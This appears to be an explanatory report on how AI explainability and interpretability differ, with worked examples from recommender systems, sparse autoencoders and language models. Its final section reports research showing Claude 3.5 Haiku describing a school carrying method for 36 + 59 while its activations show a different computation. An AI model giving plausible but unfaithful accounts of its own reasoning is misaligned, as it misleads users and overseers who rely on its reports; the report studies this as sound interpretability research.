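# Explainability and interpretability of AI systems: how they differ, and whether ordinary people need either

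## What explainability and interpretability mean

Researchers, regulators and companies ask for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be explainable and interpretable. Many writers use the two words as synonyms, and both concern people's understanding of what a system does, but they refer to understanding different things. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) gives two accounts of a car's "check engine" light. One is that the car's internal programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the other is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. A mechanic can work from the first account, but most drivers can act only on the second, which leaves out everything that happened inside the car.

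From here on, *explainability* means a system's capacity to give a person usable reasons for an output. *Interpretability* means the degree to which a human can understand a system's *mechanism*, the internal computation that turns an input into an output. The dashboard light fits these definitions a little loosely, since "take the car to a mechanic" is more advice than a reason; "the car has found a fault that may damage the engine" would be closer. Explainability depends on who receives the reasons, because what helps a loan officer may be useless to the borrower. Interpretability requires only that somebody, usually an engineer or a researcher, can follow the computation. People disagree about which matters more to ordinary users, meaning those who use a system or live with its decisions and have no technical training in it. Some hold that ordinary users need neither.

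### An unsettled vocabulary

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, trace the wish for AI systems that account for their decisions to the earliest days of AI research, particularly to expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists. The rules that produced an answer could also serve as the reasons for it, so there was little need to distinguish explainability from interpretability. Machine learning separated the reasons from the mechanism, because the system derives its own computation from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, dates research on interpreting and explaining such models to the early 1990s at the latest.

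A quarter of a century later, researchers were still calling their models interpretable without defining the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the word had no agreed meaning, a criticism the philosopher Maya Krishnan has also made since. Lipton sorted the ideas behind it into two groups: *transparency*, which concerns how the model works, and *post-hoc explanation*, which covers other information people can get from the model, such as which past cases most resemble the present one.

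Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, particularly whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. A model may be transparent at one level but not another, and on this analysis no model is interpretable just because of its type. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, can be trained with a procedure that has such a proof, but nobody can simulate one with many thousands of inputs. A deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.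 Even a weight that looks intuitive can be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Lipton also considers people, who justify their decisions in words, though the justifications may come from a different process than the decisions did. Nobody can read the decisions directly from the brain, so in the terms adopted above, people are explainable but hardly interpretable.

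Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, distinguishes the two terms by how developers build the system. Developers make an *interpretable* model by constraining its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. For example, they may force the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain input rises, or keep the number of inputs small because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. In *explainable* machine learning, they leave a complicated model as it is and build a second model that reproduces most of its behaviour. Rudin suggests calling the second model's output "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". These definitions only partly match the ones adopted above. Rudin's definition of interpretability includes being "useful to someone", which is part of explainability in this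 report. Under the report's definitions, a reason that comes directly from a simple model also counts as an explanation, even though there is no second model.

NIST's documents use the two words the other way round. Broniatowski draws on experimental psychology, where interpreting a stimulus means deriving meaning from it. An *interpretation* is the simple gist on which a person acts, and an *explanation* is a detailed description of the process that led to the output. Someone planning a day at the beach who reads a forecast and concludes that there is essentially no chance of rain is using an interpretation. A meteorologist who examines the forecasting model's coefficients and recognises an incoming cold front is using an explanation. Broniatowski therefore classes the irregular fuel flow as explanation and the trip to the mechanic as interpretation.

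The agency kept this usage in its general guidance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risks, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose. Explainability therefore concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST (2021) had used "explainable" more broadly in its four principles for explainable AI, which asked for "evidence or reasons for outcomes and processes" and so covered both ideas. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change again.

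| Usage | Understanding the mechanism | Giving a person reasons or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted here | Interpretability | Explainability |
| Lipton | Transparency | Post-hoc explanation |
| Rudin | Interpretable model, constrained in its form | Explainable machine learning, where a second model approximates the first |
| Broniatowski and NIST | Explainability | Interpretability |

A company that promises a customer "explainability" may owe them an engineering document or a sentence in plain language, depending on how the word is used.

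Thin evidence suggests that practitioners lean towards the usage adopted here. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who build or study language-processing systems, most of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Ten tied interpretability to the model's inner workings, irrespective of any particular output. Ten tied explainability to the output, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one put it. But seven considered the terms interchangeable, including at least two who also linked interpretability to the model's inner workings. The researchers approached 94 experts to find these 15, and they warn against generalising from the percentages. All the interviewees were specialists, so the study doesn't show what the words mean to the public. After recording the distinction, the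 paper uses "explainability" for both ideas.

### Kinds of explanation

Rudin separates two senses of *black box*: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. Publishing a secret formula would let people inspect and understand it, but publishing a large neural network would help much less. Sheh and Monteath point out that an engineer can always print out all of a network's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). For all but the most trivial problems, nobody could understand or use the printout. Access to a computation therefore doesn't make it interpretable. Conversely, a firm may understand its own three-rule model perfectly well while the people it scores have no way to see the rules.

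A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output, produced afterwards by a method or model separate from the computation that made the output. LIME, a method that seven of the 15 interviewees had used, is typical. Raj (2025), in *Clarifying Model Transparency*, applies it to a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. LIME removes words from a review, runs the model again on each altered version and records how much the predicted probability changes. It then fits a small linear model to the results, whose weights serve as scores for how strongly each word pushed the prediction toward positive or negative. This procedure doesn't require looking inside the original model.

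LIME produces a *local explanation*, an account of one output. A *global explanation* is an account of how the system works in general. A local explanation may apply to only a very narrow range of inputs. For example, a saliency map marks the parts of an image that a classifier's output depends on most, and Lipton notes that changing a single pixel may produce quite a different map. Raj pairs interpretability with global understanding and explainability with local, post-hoc accounts, a convenient pairing that does not always hold. An engineer may trace the mechanism behind one output, and Zhong (2026) observes that local scores pooled over a whole dataset can support a global analysis in *GFGE*, a proposed framework for describing explanation methods.

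An explanation is *faithful* if it names what caused the output. It is *plausible* if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a system in which one component makes a decision and another writes a justification for it. The developers train the second component on human-written justifications, so it learns to produce text that resembles a good human reason, but nothing guarantees that the text is connected to the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible even when the prediction is wrong, and partly for that reason treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

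*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. An implausible explanation at least invites a second look. Sheh and Monteath add that end users may be unable to tell whether an explanation comes from the decision process or is a rationalisation that merely fits the decision. Any number of explanations will fit a given decision, just as any number of curves will pass through a single point.

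An explanation can also match a system's outputs without being faithful to its computation. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a second model that relied on race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately. An explanation based on the second model ("because they are black") would be false of how the first one works. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks the approximation could not show this, and that COMPAS may well not use race beyond its correlation with age and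 criminal history. Outsiders could not check by inspecting COMPAS, because it is a trade secret.

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original everywhere would be the original. This is correct for a second model used to approximate a whole system. It is too strict a test for an explanation of a single output, which can omit most of the computation and still include a true cause.

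### Whether one property brings the other with it

Zhong finds three positions in the literature on how interpretability and explainability relate, based on a selective review that doesn't show how common each position is. Some researchers treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, and hold that if a model's mechanism is transparent, its outputs can be explained by default. Others hold that an explainable model is interpretable by default, but that an interpretable one may not yield a valid explanation. Many, especially in surveys and applied work, use the words interchangeably. Raj holds that every interpretable model is explainable but not every explainable model is interpretable. Under the definitions used here, neither property guarantees the other, as two invented cases show.

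Suppose a passport office checks photographs with a large neural network. The network rejects a woman's picture, and the website displays a message that glare on her glasses hides her left eye. She takes the glasses off and the next picture passes. The website finds such reasons by retouching one region of a rejected photograph at a time and rerunning the network until the verdict changes. Nobody at the office can trace how the network's millions of weights turn the pixels into a verdict, so the system is barely interpretable. But it is explainable, because the woman received a reason she could act on. The reason was local and post-hoc, and there is fair evidence that it was faithful, since removing the glare reversed the verdict.

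Now suppose that a lender scores applicants with this formula and refuses anyone below 1.5:

score = 2.1 − 0.9*b* + 0.4*a* − 0.6*c*

Here *b* is the applicant's credit card balance, *a* the number of years at the present address and *c* the number of recent applications for credit, each measured in standard deviations above the average for applicants. A man with *b* = 1.2, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.2 scores 2.1 − 1.08 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 1.34, and the lender turns him down. A statistician can check this by hand and say what every term stands for, so the model is both simulatable and decomposable. The lender sends the man the formula and his three values, but he does not know what a standard deviation is and cannot tell what counted against him or what he could do about it.

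A short calculation gives a usable reason. If one standard deviation of card balance is £1,500, the missing 0.16 points correspond to 0.16 ÷ 0.9 × 1,500, or about £270. "You would have qualified with £270 less on your card" is both usable and faithful, but somebody has to do the calculation and write the sentence. Zhong likewise argues that even an intrinsically interpretable model needs someone to communicate the relevant result. Such a model does make a faithful reason easy to derive, but only for a person who can read the model. The translation is harder when the inputs have no everyday meaning. As Zhong notes, a method may correctly score the influence of latent features, which are quantities a system constructs from data, and still produce nothing that a user can understand.

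## A recommendation: how it is computed and how it is explained

A *recommender* chooses and ranks a few items, such as films, posts or products, from a large collection for a particular person. Recommenders work almost entirely with latent features. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Platforms keep their algorithms secret, so the paper draws on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalistic investigations and leaked documents. Each kind of source has its limits, but together they showed the same design patterns.

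### From a viewing history to a score

Modern recommenders rely heavily on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which they represent users and items. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, describe a widely used design with two "towers". One tower computes the user's embedding, the other computes the item's, and a scoring function combines them into a prediction of how well the item suits the user. The simplest scoring function is the *dot product*, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

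score = u₁i₁ + u₂i₂ + … + uₙiₙ

The numbers come from training. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a model on about 9.1 million Amazon ratings of fashion products by 1.1 million people. The ratings covered only about 0.004% of the possible person-product pairs. The researchers counted any rating, even a bad one, as a sign of interest. They gave every person and product an embedding of 20 numbers, and adjusted the numbers until pairs that occurred in the data tended to score higher than randomly drawn pairs that did not. The model received no titles, categories or pictures, so if two dresses ended up with similar embeddings, it was because similar people had rated them.

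The individual numbers usually have no everyday meaning. Applying the same rotation to all the user and product embeddings would change the numbers but leave every dot product the same. Training on dot products therefore does not favour a version in which, for example, the seventh number stands for dresses.

Suppose a film service uses embeddings of two numbers and computes a user's embedding by averaging the embeddings of the films the user has watched. One user has watched X1 = (1.0, 0), X2 = (0.8, 0.2) and X3 = (0.6, 0.4), so the user's embedding is (0.8, 0.2). The service has two films left to offer, A = (0.9, 0.1) and B = (0.2, 0.9). A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and B scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34, so the service recommends A. Because the user's embedding is an average of three films, each watched film contributes a third of its own dot product with A to A's score.

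| Film watched | Contribution to A's score | A's score without this film | B's score without this film |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.300 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| X2 | 0.247 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| X3 | 0.193 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

The service could truthfully display "because you watched X1", since X1 contributes the most. But X1 is not necessary for the recommendation. Without it, the user's embedding becomes (0.7, 0.3), and A still scores higher than B, 0.66 to 0.41. A user who deletes X1 from their history to get rid of A will still see A at the top.

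Deleting a film can even raise a score that the film contributes to. X3 contributes 0.193 to A's score, but deleting it raises the score to 0.82, because X3 is the film least similar to A and lowers the average. Deleting X2 doesn't change the score, because its similarity to A equals the average of all three. A would beat B if the user had watched only one of the three films, whichever one it was. The explanation "You watch films like this" would be vaguer than "because you watched X1", but closer to what produced the recommendation.

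Whether X1 is necessary also depends on what else is in the catalogue. Suppose the service adds a film C = (0.8, 0.4). With the full history, C scores 0.72, just below A. Without X1, C scores 0.68 and A only 0.66, so C ranks first. X1 is now a necessary cause of the recommendation, although the user, X1 and A have not changed. The result of a *counterfactual test*, which changes one thing in the input and runs the system again, can therefore depend on films the user has never heard of.

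The contributions add up to the score only because this service averages the films and uses a dot product. Arviv and colleagues also studied a recommender that passes the two embeddings through a small neural network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, which process a viewing history in order and predict the next item. In a transformer, the effect of one film can depend on the films around it, so X1 may have no fixed share of the score. An engineer can still delete X1 and run the system again to see how the score changes.

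### The pipeline around the score

A platform with millions of items does not simply calculate every score and show the highest. Modern recommenders are pipelines that start from the whole set of available items and narrow it down in stages, as Thorburn and colleagues describe. The chip maker NVIDIA lists four stages for its Merlin recommendation software:

1. *Retrieval* collects a reasonably relevant set of candidates.
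2. *Filtering* removes unwanted items that the model could hardly be trained to exclude.
3. *Scoring*, or ranking, estimates the user's interest in each remaining candidate.
4. *Ordering* arranges the results to suit other needs or constraints of the business.

A film can therefore miss the top of the list for reasons unrelated to the user's taste. The service may not be licensed to show it in the user's country, or may limit how many similar films appear in a row. An explanation based on the dot product would leave out these reasons.

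Engineers can argue that a pipeline supplies reasons even if nobody can interpret the model inside it. Suppose one retrieval program collects films similar to X1, another collects films popular in the user's country, and a third collects new releases. Each program tags its candidates, and the website turns the winning film's tag into "because you watched X1" or "popular near you" without anyone having to examine the scoring model. The tag also accurately records one step, since the film did enter the pipeline by that route. A user puzzled by a cooking show in a language they don't speak might be satisfied to learn that it is popular locally.

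This argument works for how a film became a candidate, but less well for why that film was ranked first. If the retrieval program takes every film whose dot product with X1 is above 0.5, it retrieves both A (0.9) and C (0.8) and tags them "because you watched X1". In a real catalogue, several hundred candidates might share a tag, and the ranking model might have ranked one of them first because of its popularity. A film can also be retrieved by two routes, and then removing the route named on the label would not remove the film.

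### Reasons a platform can show

"Because you watched X1" is a reason based on a similar item. A platform can produce it by finding the watched film that contributed most to the score, or the one whose embedding is most similar to the recommended film's. With a plain average and dot products, both methods pick the same film. They may pick different films if the recommender gives more weight to recent viewing, and then only the first method reflects how the recommender treated this user.

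A platform can also explain a recommendation by referring to similar users, as in "viewers like you enjoyed this". Some recommenders find the people whose histories most resemble the user's and recommend what those people liked, so the explanation describes the computation. Alfasi and colleagues count these neighbourhood methods among the interpretable models, but note that interpretable models often predict less well than unconstrained embedding models. In an embedding model, other viewers affect A's score only through training, which sets A's numbers. The platform can still count how many of the user's nearest neighbours watched A, and that count may be correct even though the recommender never used it.

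Reasons based on attributes, such as "because you like science fiction", are less closely connected to how many recommenders work. A model trained only on who watched what has no input for genre. The platform takes the genre from its catalogue and compares it with the user's history afterwards, so the reason is post-hoc. In *Description-based Post-hoc Explanation for Twitter List Recommendations*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Behkamal and Kahani (2024) use a similar method to explain recommendations of Twitter Lists, which are collections of accounts that users put together. They observe that accurate prediction models may not offer easily understood reasons, so they take the reasons from the Lists' descriptions.

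A language model can write a fluent reason for recommending a film from the film's description and the user's history, without access to the recommender's score. To limit this, Leng, Liu and Ruiz, in *Interpretable Recommendations and User-Centric Explanations*, first identify the neighbouring users and businesses that most influenced a recommendation, and the observable attributes that account for their importance. The language model may cite only these. The procedure generates and scores several candidate plans and narratives. The resulting explanation reflects how the recommender reached its result only to the extent that the measures of influence are accurate.

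Another approach is to compute recommendations from text that people can read. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a recommender built on a language model, which works from a written profile of each user. Users can read their profiles to see what the system has recorded about them. This makes the system easier to explain, but it doesn't show how the model uses the profiles. To study that, the researchers had to extract the model's hidden activations and average them into one vector per user.

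### Rewriting embeddings as features

"Because you like science fiction" would have a better claim to be faithful if the embeddings contained something that corresponded to science fiction. Researchers look for such things with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, use a version with two steps:

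a = TopK(ReLU(W_enc·(e − b) + c))

reconstruction = W_dec·a + b

Here *e* is the original embedding and *a* is the list of feature activations. Training adjusts the encoder weights W_enc, the decoder weights W_dec and the offsets *b* and *c* to bring the reconstruction close to the original. ReLU replaces negative activations with zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the original space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation, sums the results and adds *b*. Klenitskiy and colleagues leave out TopK and penalise the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them towards zero.

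An invented autoencoder for the film service might have three features: "space adventure" with direction (1, 0), "courtroom drama" with (0, 1) and "heist" with (0.6, 0.8). If K is 2 and *b* is zero, film A could have activations of 0.825 for space adventure and 0.125 for heist, because 0.825 × (1, 0) + 0.125 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 0.1). The user's dot product is 0.8 with space adventure and 0.64 with heist, so A's score splits into 0.825 × 0.8 = 0.66 and 0.125 × 0.64 = 0.08. The recommender never received a genre, but "mostly because it is a space adventure" would now describe what makes up the score.

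However, A also equals 0.9 of space adventure plus 0.1 of courtroom drama. Both versions reconstruct the embedding exactly with two features, but they give somewhat different reasons for the same recommendation. Accurate reconstruction alone therefore does not show that the features are the right ones.

A small error in the reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a small change in the recommendations. Suppose the autoencoder makes A's first number too low by 0.03. A's score falls from 0.74 to 0.716, which puts it behind C, at 0.72. The same error in the second number lowers A's score only to 0.734, so A stays first. Arviv and colleagues therefore train their autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as the embeddings. Without the prediction requirement, the recommendations matched the original ones poorly. Giving that requirement too much weight made the features less sparse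 and harder to interpret.

Researchers face a similar compromise over how many features may be active at once. Spišák and colleagues tested how well recommenders placed films held back from the model in the top 20. Their best-performing case kept about 95% of its original performance with 32 active features per user. With eight, it kept 87% of its score on a related measure that gives more credit for hits near the top. Another kind of recommender lost much more when they rewrote its embeddings, so they warn against assuming the method suits every design.

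Klenitskiy and colleagues report the whole range for a transformer trained on film ratings, using an autoencoder with 2,048 features and varying the penalty on activations. Ranking quality here measures how well the model predicts the next film.

| Features active on average | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| Original model, no autoencoder | 0.100 |
| 102.1 | 0.098 |
| 29.0 | 0.095 |
| 9.3 | 0.087 |
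| 2.7 | 0.058 |

They chose the setting with about 100 active features, where the features matched genres best. That is far more than the seven or so things Rudin thinks people can hold in mind. A platform could show a user only the strongest few, but the rewritten embedding would account for less of what the recommender does.

### Features researchers have found

An autoencoder produces features without names. To name one, researchers collect the items or users that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common. Arviv and colleagues gave this task to the language model GPT-4.5 and checked the names against genre labels from MovieLens, a film dataset. In a recommender that used dot products, the 50 films that most strongly activated the horror feature were all horror films. The comedy and science fiction features matched their labels equally well, but only 52% of the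 top films for the crime feature were labeled as crime. The researchers attribute some of the weaker results to missing labels. Other features corresponded to films from a particular period, such as 1990s action films, and one tracked popularity. If the popularity feature contributed much to a film's score, the explanation "because you like thrillers" would leave out part of the cause.

Looking only at the top 50 can make a feature seem better than it is, because it may be inactive for many other films of the same genre. Klenitskiy and colleagues also measured how often the best feature for each genre was active when the genre was present. The average across all genres was 57%, with 89% for horror and 37% for drama. Spišák and colleagues compared features with tags written by viewers. Tags for particular people and characters, such as Quentin Tarantino and James Bond, corresponded to relatively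 few features, while "boring" was spread over many. So a recommender trained only on people's choices can learn directions that match human categories, but it matches some categories much better than others.

Alfasi and colleagues looked for such directions in their fashion recommender. They used a nested autoencoder to convert each product's 20-number embedding into 50 features. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the embedding roughly from the first five features, more accurately from the first ten, and so on up to 50, which should make the early features broad and the later ones specific. Claude Opus 4.5 named each feature from the titles and categories of the 25 products that activated it most. Most early features got labels as general as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", while later ones referred to particular kinds of women's clothing, footwear and accessories.

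Six of the 50 features responded mainly to women's fashion. The paper places all six among the later features, but one of them is number 3. The products that activate feature 3 also had one of the lowest similarity scores, 0.076, in a range of about 0.075 to 0.201 across the 50 features. These products shared a sensible label even though the recommender gave them rather different embeddings. A label that makes sense to a person is therefore weak evidence that the feature is a single thing inside the recommender.

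The researchers then tested whether the six features affected recommendations. For 50 randomly chosen users, they multiplied the activations of these features by 1.5 or by 0.5 and compared the top 50 products before and after. Women's products made up 53% of the original recommendations, 54% after the increase and 52% after the decrease, so each change amounted to half a product in a list of 50. The changes went in the expected direction, and reducing the features made bras, lingerie and flat shoes less common. But the lists overlapped with the originals by about 97%, and the paper gives neither a margin of error nor a comparison with six other features changed by the same factor. The researchers had also trained the autoencoder on products but changed the features in the representations of users. The test suggests that the features have some influence on recommendations, but it doesn't show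 that they explain why a particular person saw a particular dress.

They also say that the nested autoencoder did not measurably worsen the recommendations. They compared it with an ordinary autoencoder, and the two shared 87.5% of their top ten recommendations across 20 users. The paper gives no corresponding figures for the original recommender, so readers can't tell how much either autoencoder changed the recommendations.

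### Users as mixtures of habits

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, offer a reason to expect readable features in users' embeddings. The researchers, who work at Amazon, assume that each person's behaviour is a mixture of a few *behavioural modes*, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and that each purchase comes from one of them. If a user's embedding is the average of the embeddings of everything they bought, then it should be roughly

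u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where each *d* is the average embedding of purchases made in one mode and each *w* is that mode's share of the user's behaviour. Someone who is 70% dog lover and 30% new parent would have an embedding of about 0.7 times the first direction plus 0.3 times the second. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs embeddings in just this form, so it might be able to recover the modes. For transformers the equation is only an approximation, and it depends on further assumptions.

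Nobody knows the true modes of real customers, so the researchers created 100,000 artificial customers. They defined 75 modes, assigned two to six to each customer, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write matching purchase histories, with 5 to 20% of the orders unrelated to the customer's modes. They trained a transformer recommender on the histories and an autoencoder on the resulting embeddings. They counted a mode as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the mode's true direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 modes (97%). *K-means encoding*, which sorts customers into clusters and describes each customer by their similarity to the cluster centres, recovered 52%.

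The autoencoder was less successful at estimating how much of each mode a given customer had. Its estimates had an average similarity of 0.58 to the true mixtures, while the best possible linear method would have reached 0.78. On embeddings made by simple averaging, it also tended to split one mode among several features. The typical correlation between a feature and its best-matching mode was about 0.35, and rose to about 0.70 after the researchers merged similar features. Explanations depend on the estimates for each customer, because a user wants to know which habits led to their own recommendation, not which habits exist in the whole population. The artificial customers behaved as the theory assumes, so the experiment tests whether the method can find modes that exist, not whether real people have them.

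For real customers, the researchers used 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 Americans who had also answered a survey about life events. A language model named each feature by comparing purchase histories that activated it with histories that did not. Another model then selected the features relevant to a search such as "new parents", and the researchers ranked the customers by those features. For two events, becoming a parent and moving house, the top of the ranking contained on average 5.3 times as many people who had reported the event as a random selection would. The figure was 4.3 for K-means encoding and 2.1 for a search based on product category names.

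On film ratings, the autoencoder and K-means encoding were about equally good at ranking users. On the same measure, the autoencoder scored 2.53 against 2.16 for K-means with one transformer and 2.38 against 2.41 with another, and neither difference was statistically significant. Kozaczuk and colleagues think the autoencoder's advantage is that its features repeat one another less. When they looked for the features that best described the audience of *Jurassic Park*, all five from K-means encoding were variations on comedy, while the autoencoder's five covered thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction. These results are fair evidence that the features correspond to real differences between people. But unlike Alfasi and colleagues, the researchers did not change the features and observe the recommendations, so the results are not evidence that a recommender used "new parent" to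 choose anything.

The same searches create a privacy risk, as Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who holds the embeddings and the histories of some example users could search in plain English for people who have recently had a child. Named features also let whoever holds the data find sensitive directions and remove them. Customers would learn what their own embeddings contain only if the company chose to show them.

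## A chatbot's answer: how it is computed and how it is explained

A film service can show its users a reason only if its engineers built something to produce one. Chatbot users can ask "why?" and nearly always get a fluent reply. But the *large language model* behind the chatbot computes this reply the same way it computed the answer, so the reply is not a record of how the model produced the answer.

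### One token at a time

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and starts with an embedding for each one. The transformer behind the chatbot keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, at each token's position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a memory shared by all the layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within a position.

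In the first layer, the activations at a position represent little more than the token itself. By the last layer, they determine the prediction of the next token. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, essentially by taking the dot product of the final activations and a list of numbers for that token, much as a recommender scores a film. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all tokens)

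If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 5 and 3, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. A 200-token answer requires running the model 200 times.

When a user asks "why?", the model again computes which tokens should follow, this time from text that includes the original question and its answer. Its attention layers can draw on activations from the positions where it computed the answer, so some trace of that computation may influence the explanation. But the model can also imitate explanations in its training data without using any such trace.

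### Where a reason can come from

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two phone contracts is cheaper over a year. One costs £12 a month plus a £60 set-up fee, and the other costs £16 a month with no fee. The chatbot recommends the second and, when asked why, says that the set-up fee outweighs the lower monthly price. Anyone can use this reason, and it is correct, since the contracts cost £204 and £192. But it would be correct even if the model had never compared the totals. The model may simply favour contracts without a fee, in which case it would also recommend the second contract over two years, when the first is cheaper (£348 against £384). An explanation requested after the answer is therefore post-hoc, even though the same model produces it. It reflects how the answer was computed only to the extent that it draws on the activations from that computation.

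Many chatbots also write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. If the company displays it, the user can check working such as "12 × 12 + 60 = 204 and 16 × 12 = 192". This reasoning is more closely tied to the mechanism, because the model computes its answer partly from these tokens. An engineer can test the connection by changing 192 to 292 and letting the model continue. If the recommendation switches to the first contract, the written total affected it. If the recommendation stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way. A chain of thought that passes this test can still leave out other influences, such as the order in which the user listed the contracts.

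Researchers can study a model's activations, the numbers inside the network, without relying on what the model writes about itself. They record the activations, look for signs that the network represents the two totals, and change those numbers to see whether the answer changes. This method is the most closely tied to the mechanism, though errors can arise when researchers translate activations into words, as they can when a sparse autoencoder rewrites embeddings. It requires access to the model's internals, which the customers of a commercial chatbot don't have. Engineers and researchers can use the results directly, but an ordinary user benefits only if one of them puts the results into words.

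### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares the explanation a model gives when asked with a reading of its activations. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens.

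To find out how the model had actually got there, the researchers built an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that led to one particular output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features, sparse like those of an autoencoder, stand in for the neurons of the MLP layers.
2. Run the replacement model on the prompt. Copy the attention patterns from the original model, and add "error nodes" for everything the features fail to reproduce.
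3. Start from the output, "95", and calculate how much each active feature contributed to it, then how much earlier features contributed to those.
4. Remove the features and links that contributed little, and group the remaining features by the role they play.

Copying the attention patterns keeps the third step simple, because a feature's direct contribution to the next feature is then its activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 adds 0.8 to the next feature's input. Contributions from different features are added together.

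The researchers named each feature by plotting when it was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 is easy to recognise on the plot. The graph for 36 + 59 contained two main paths, which ran in parallel.

| Stage | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | It is near 57 | It ends in 9 |
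| Combining the numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The graph for the conversation in which Claude described carrying the 1 contained the same features, so the mismatch doesn't come from comparing two different prompts.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disabled the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the rough-size path but didn't affect the last-digit path. With the 6 suppressed, Claude seemed to be adding 9 to itself.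 By the same pattern, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 turned up in contexts that hardly look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the year in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year of that volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

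Claude's account of carrying the 1 is plausible, and a child checking the sum could use it. It is not faithful to the paths in the graph, although the school method also relies on knowing by heart that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to do sums by a separate process. The evidence for the two paths is stronger than the evidence that no carrying took place, because the graph omits whatever the error nodes contain and doesn't explain the attention patterns.

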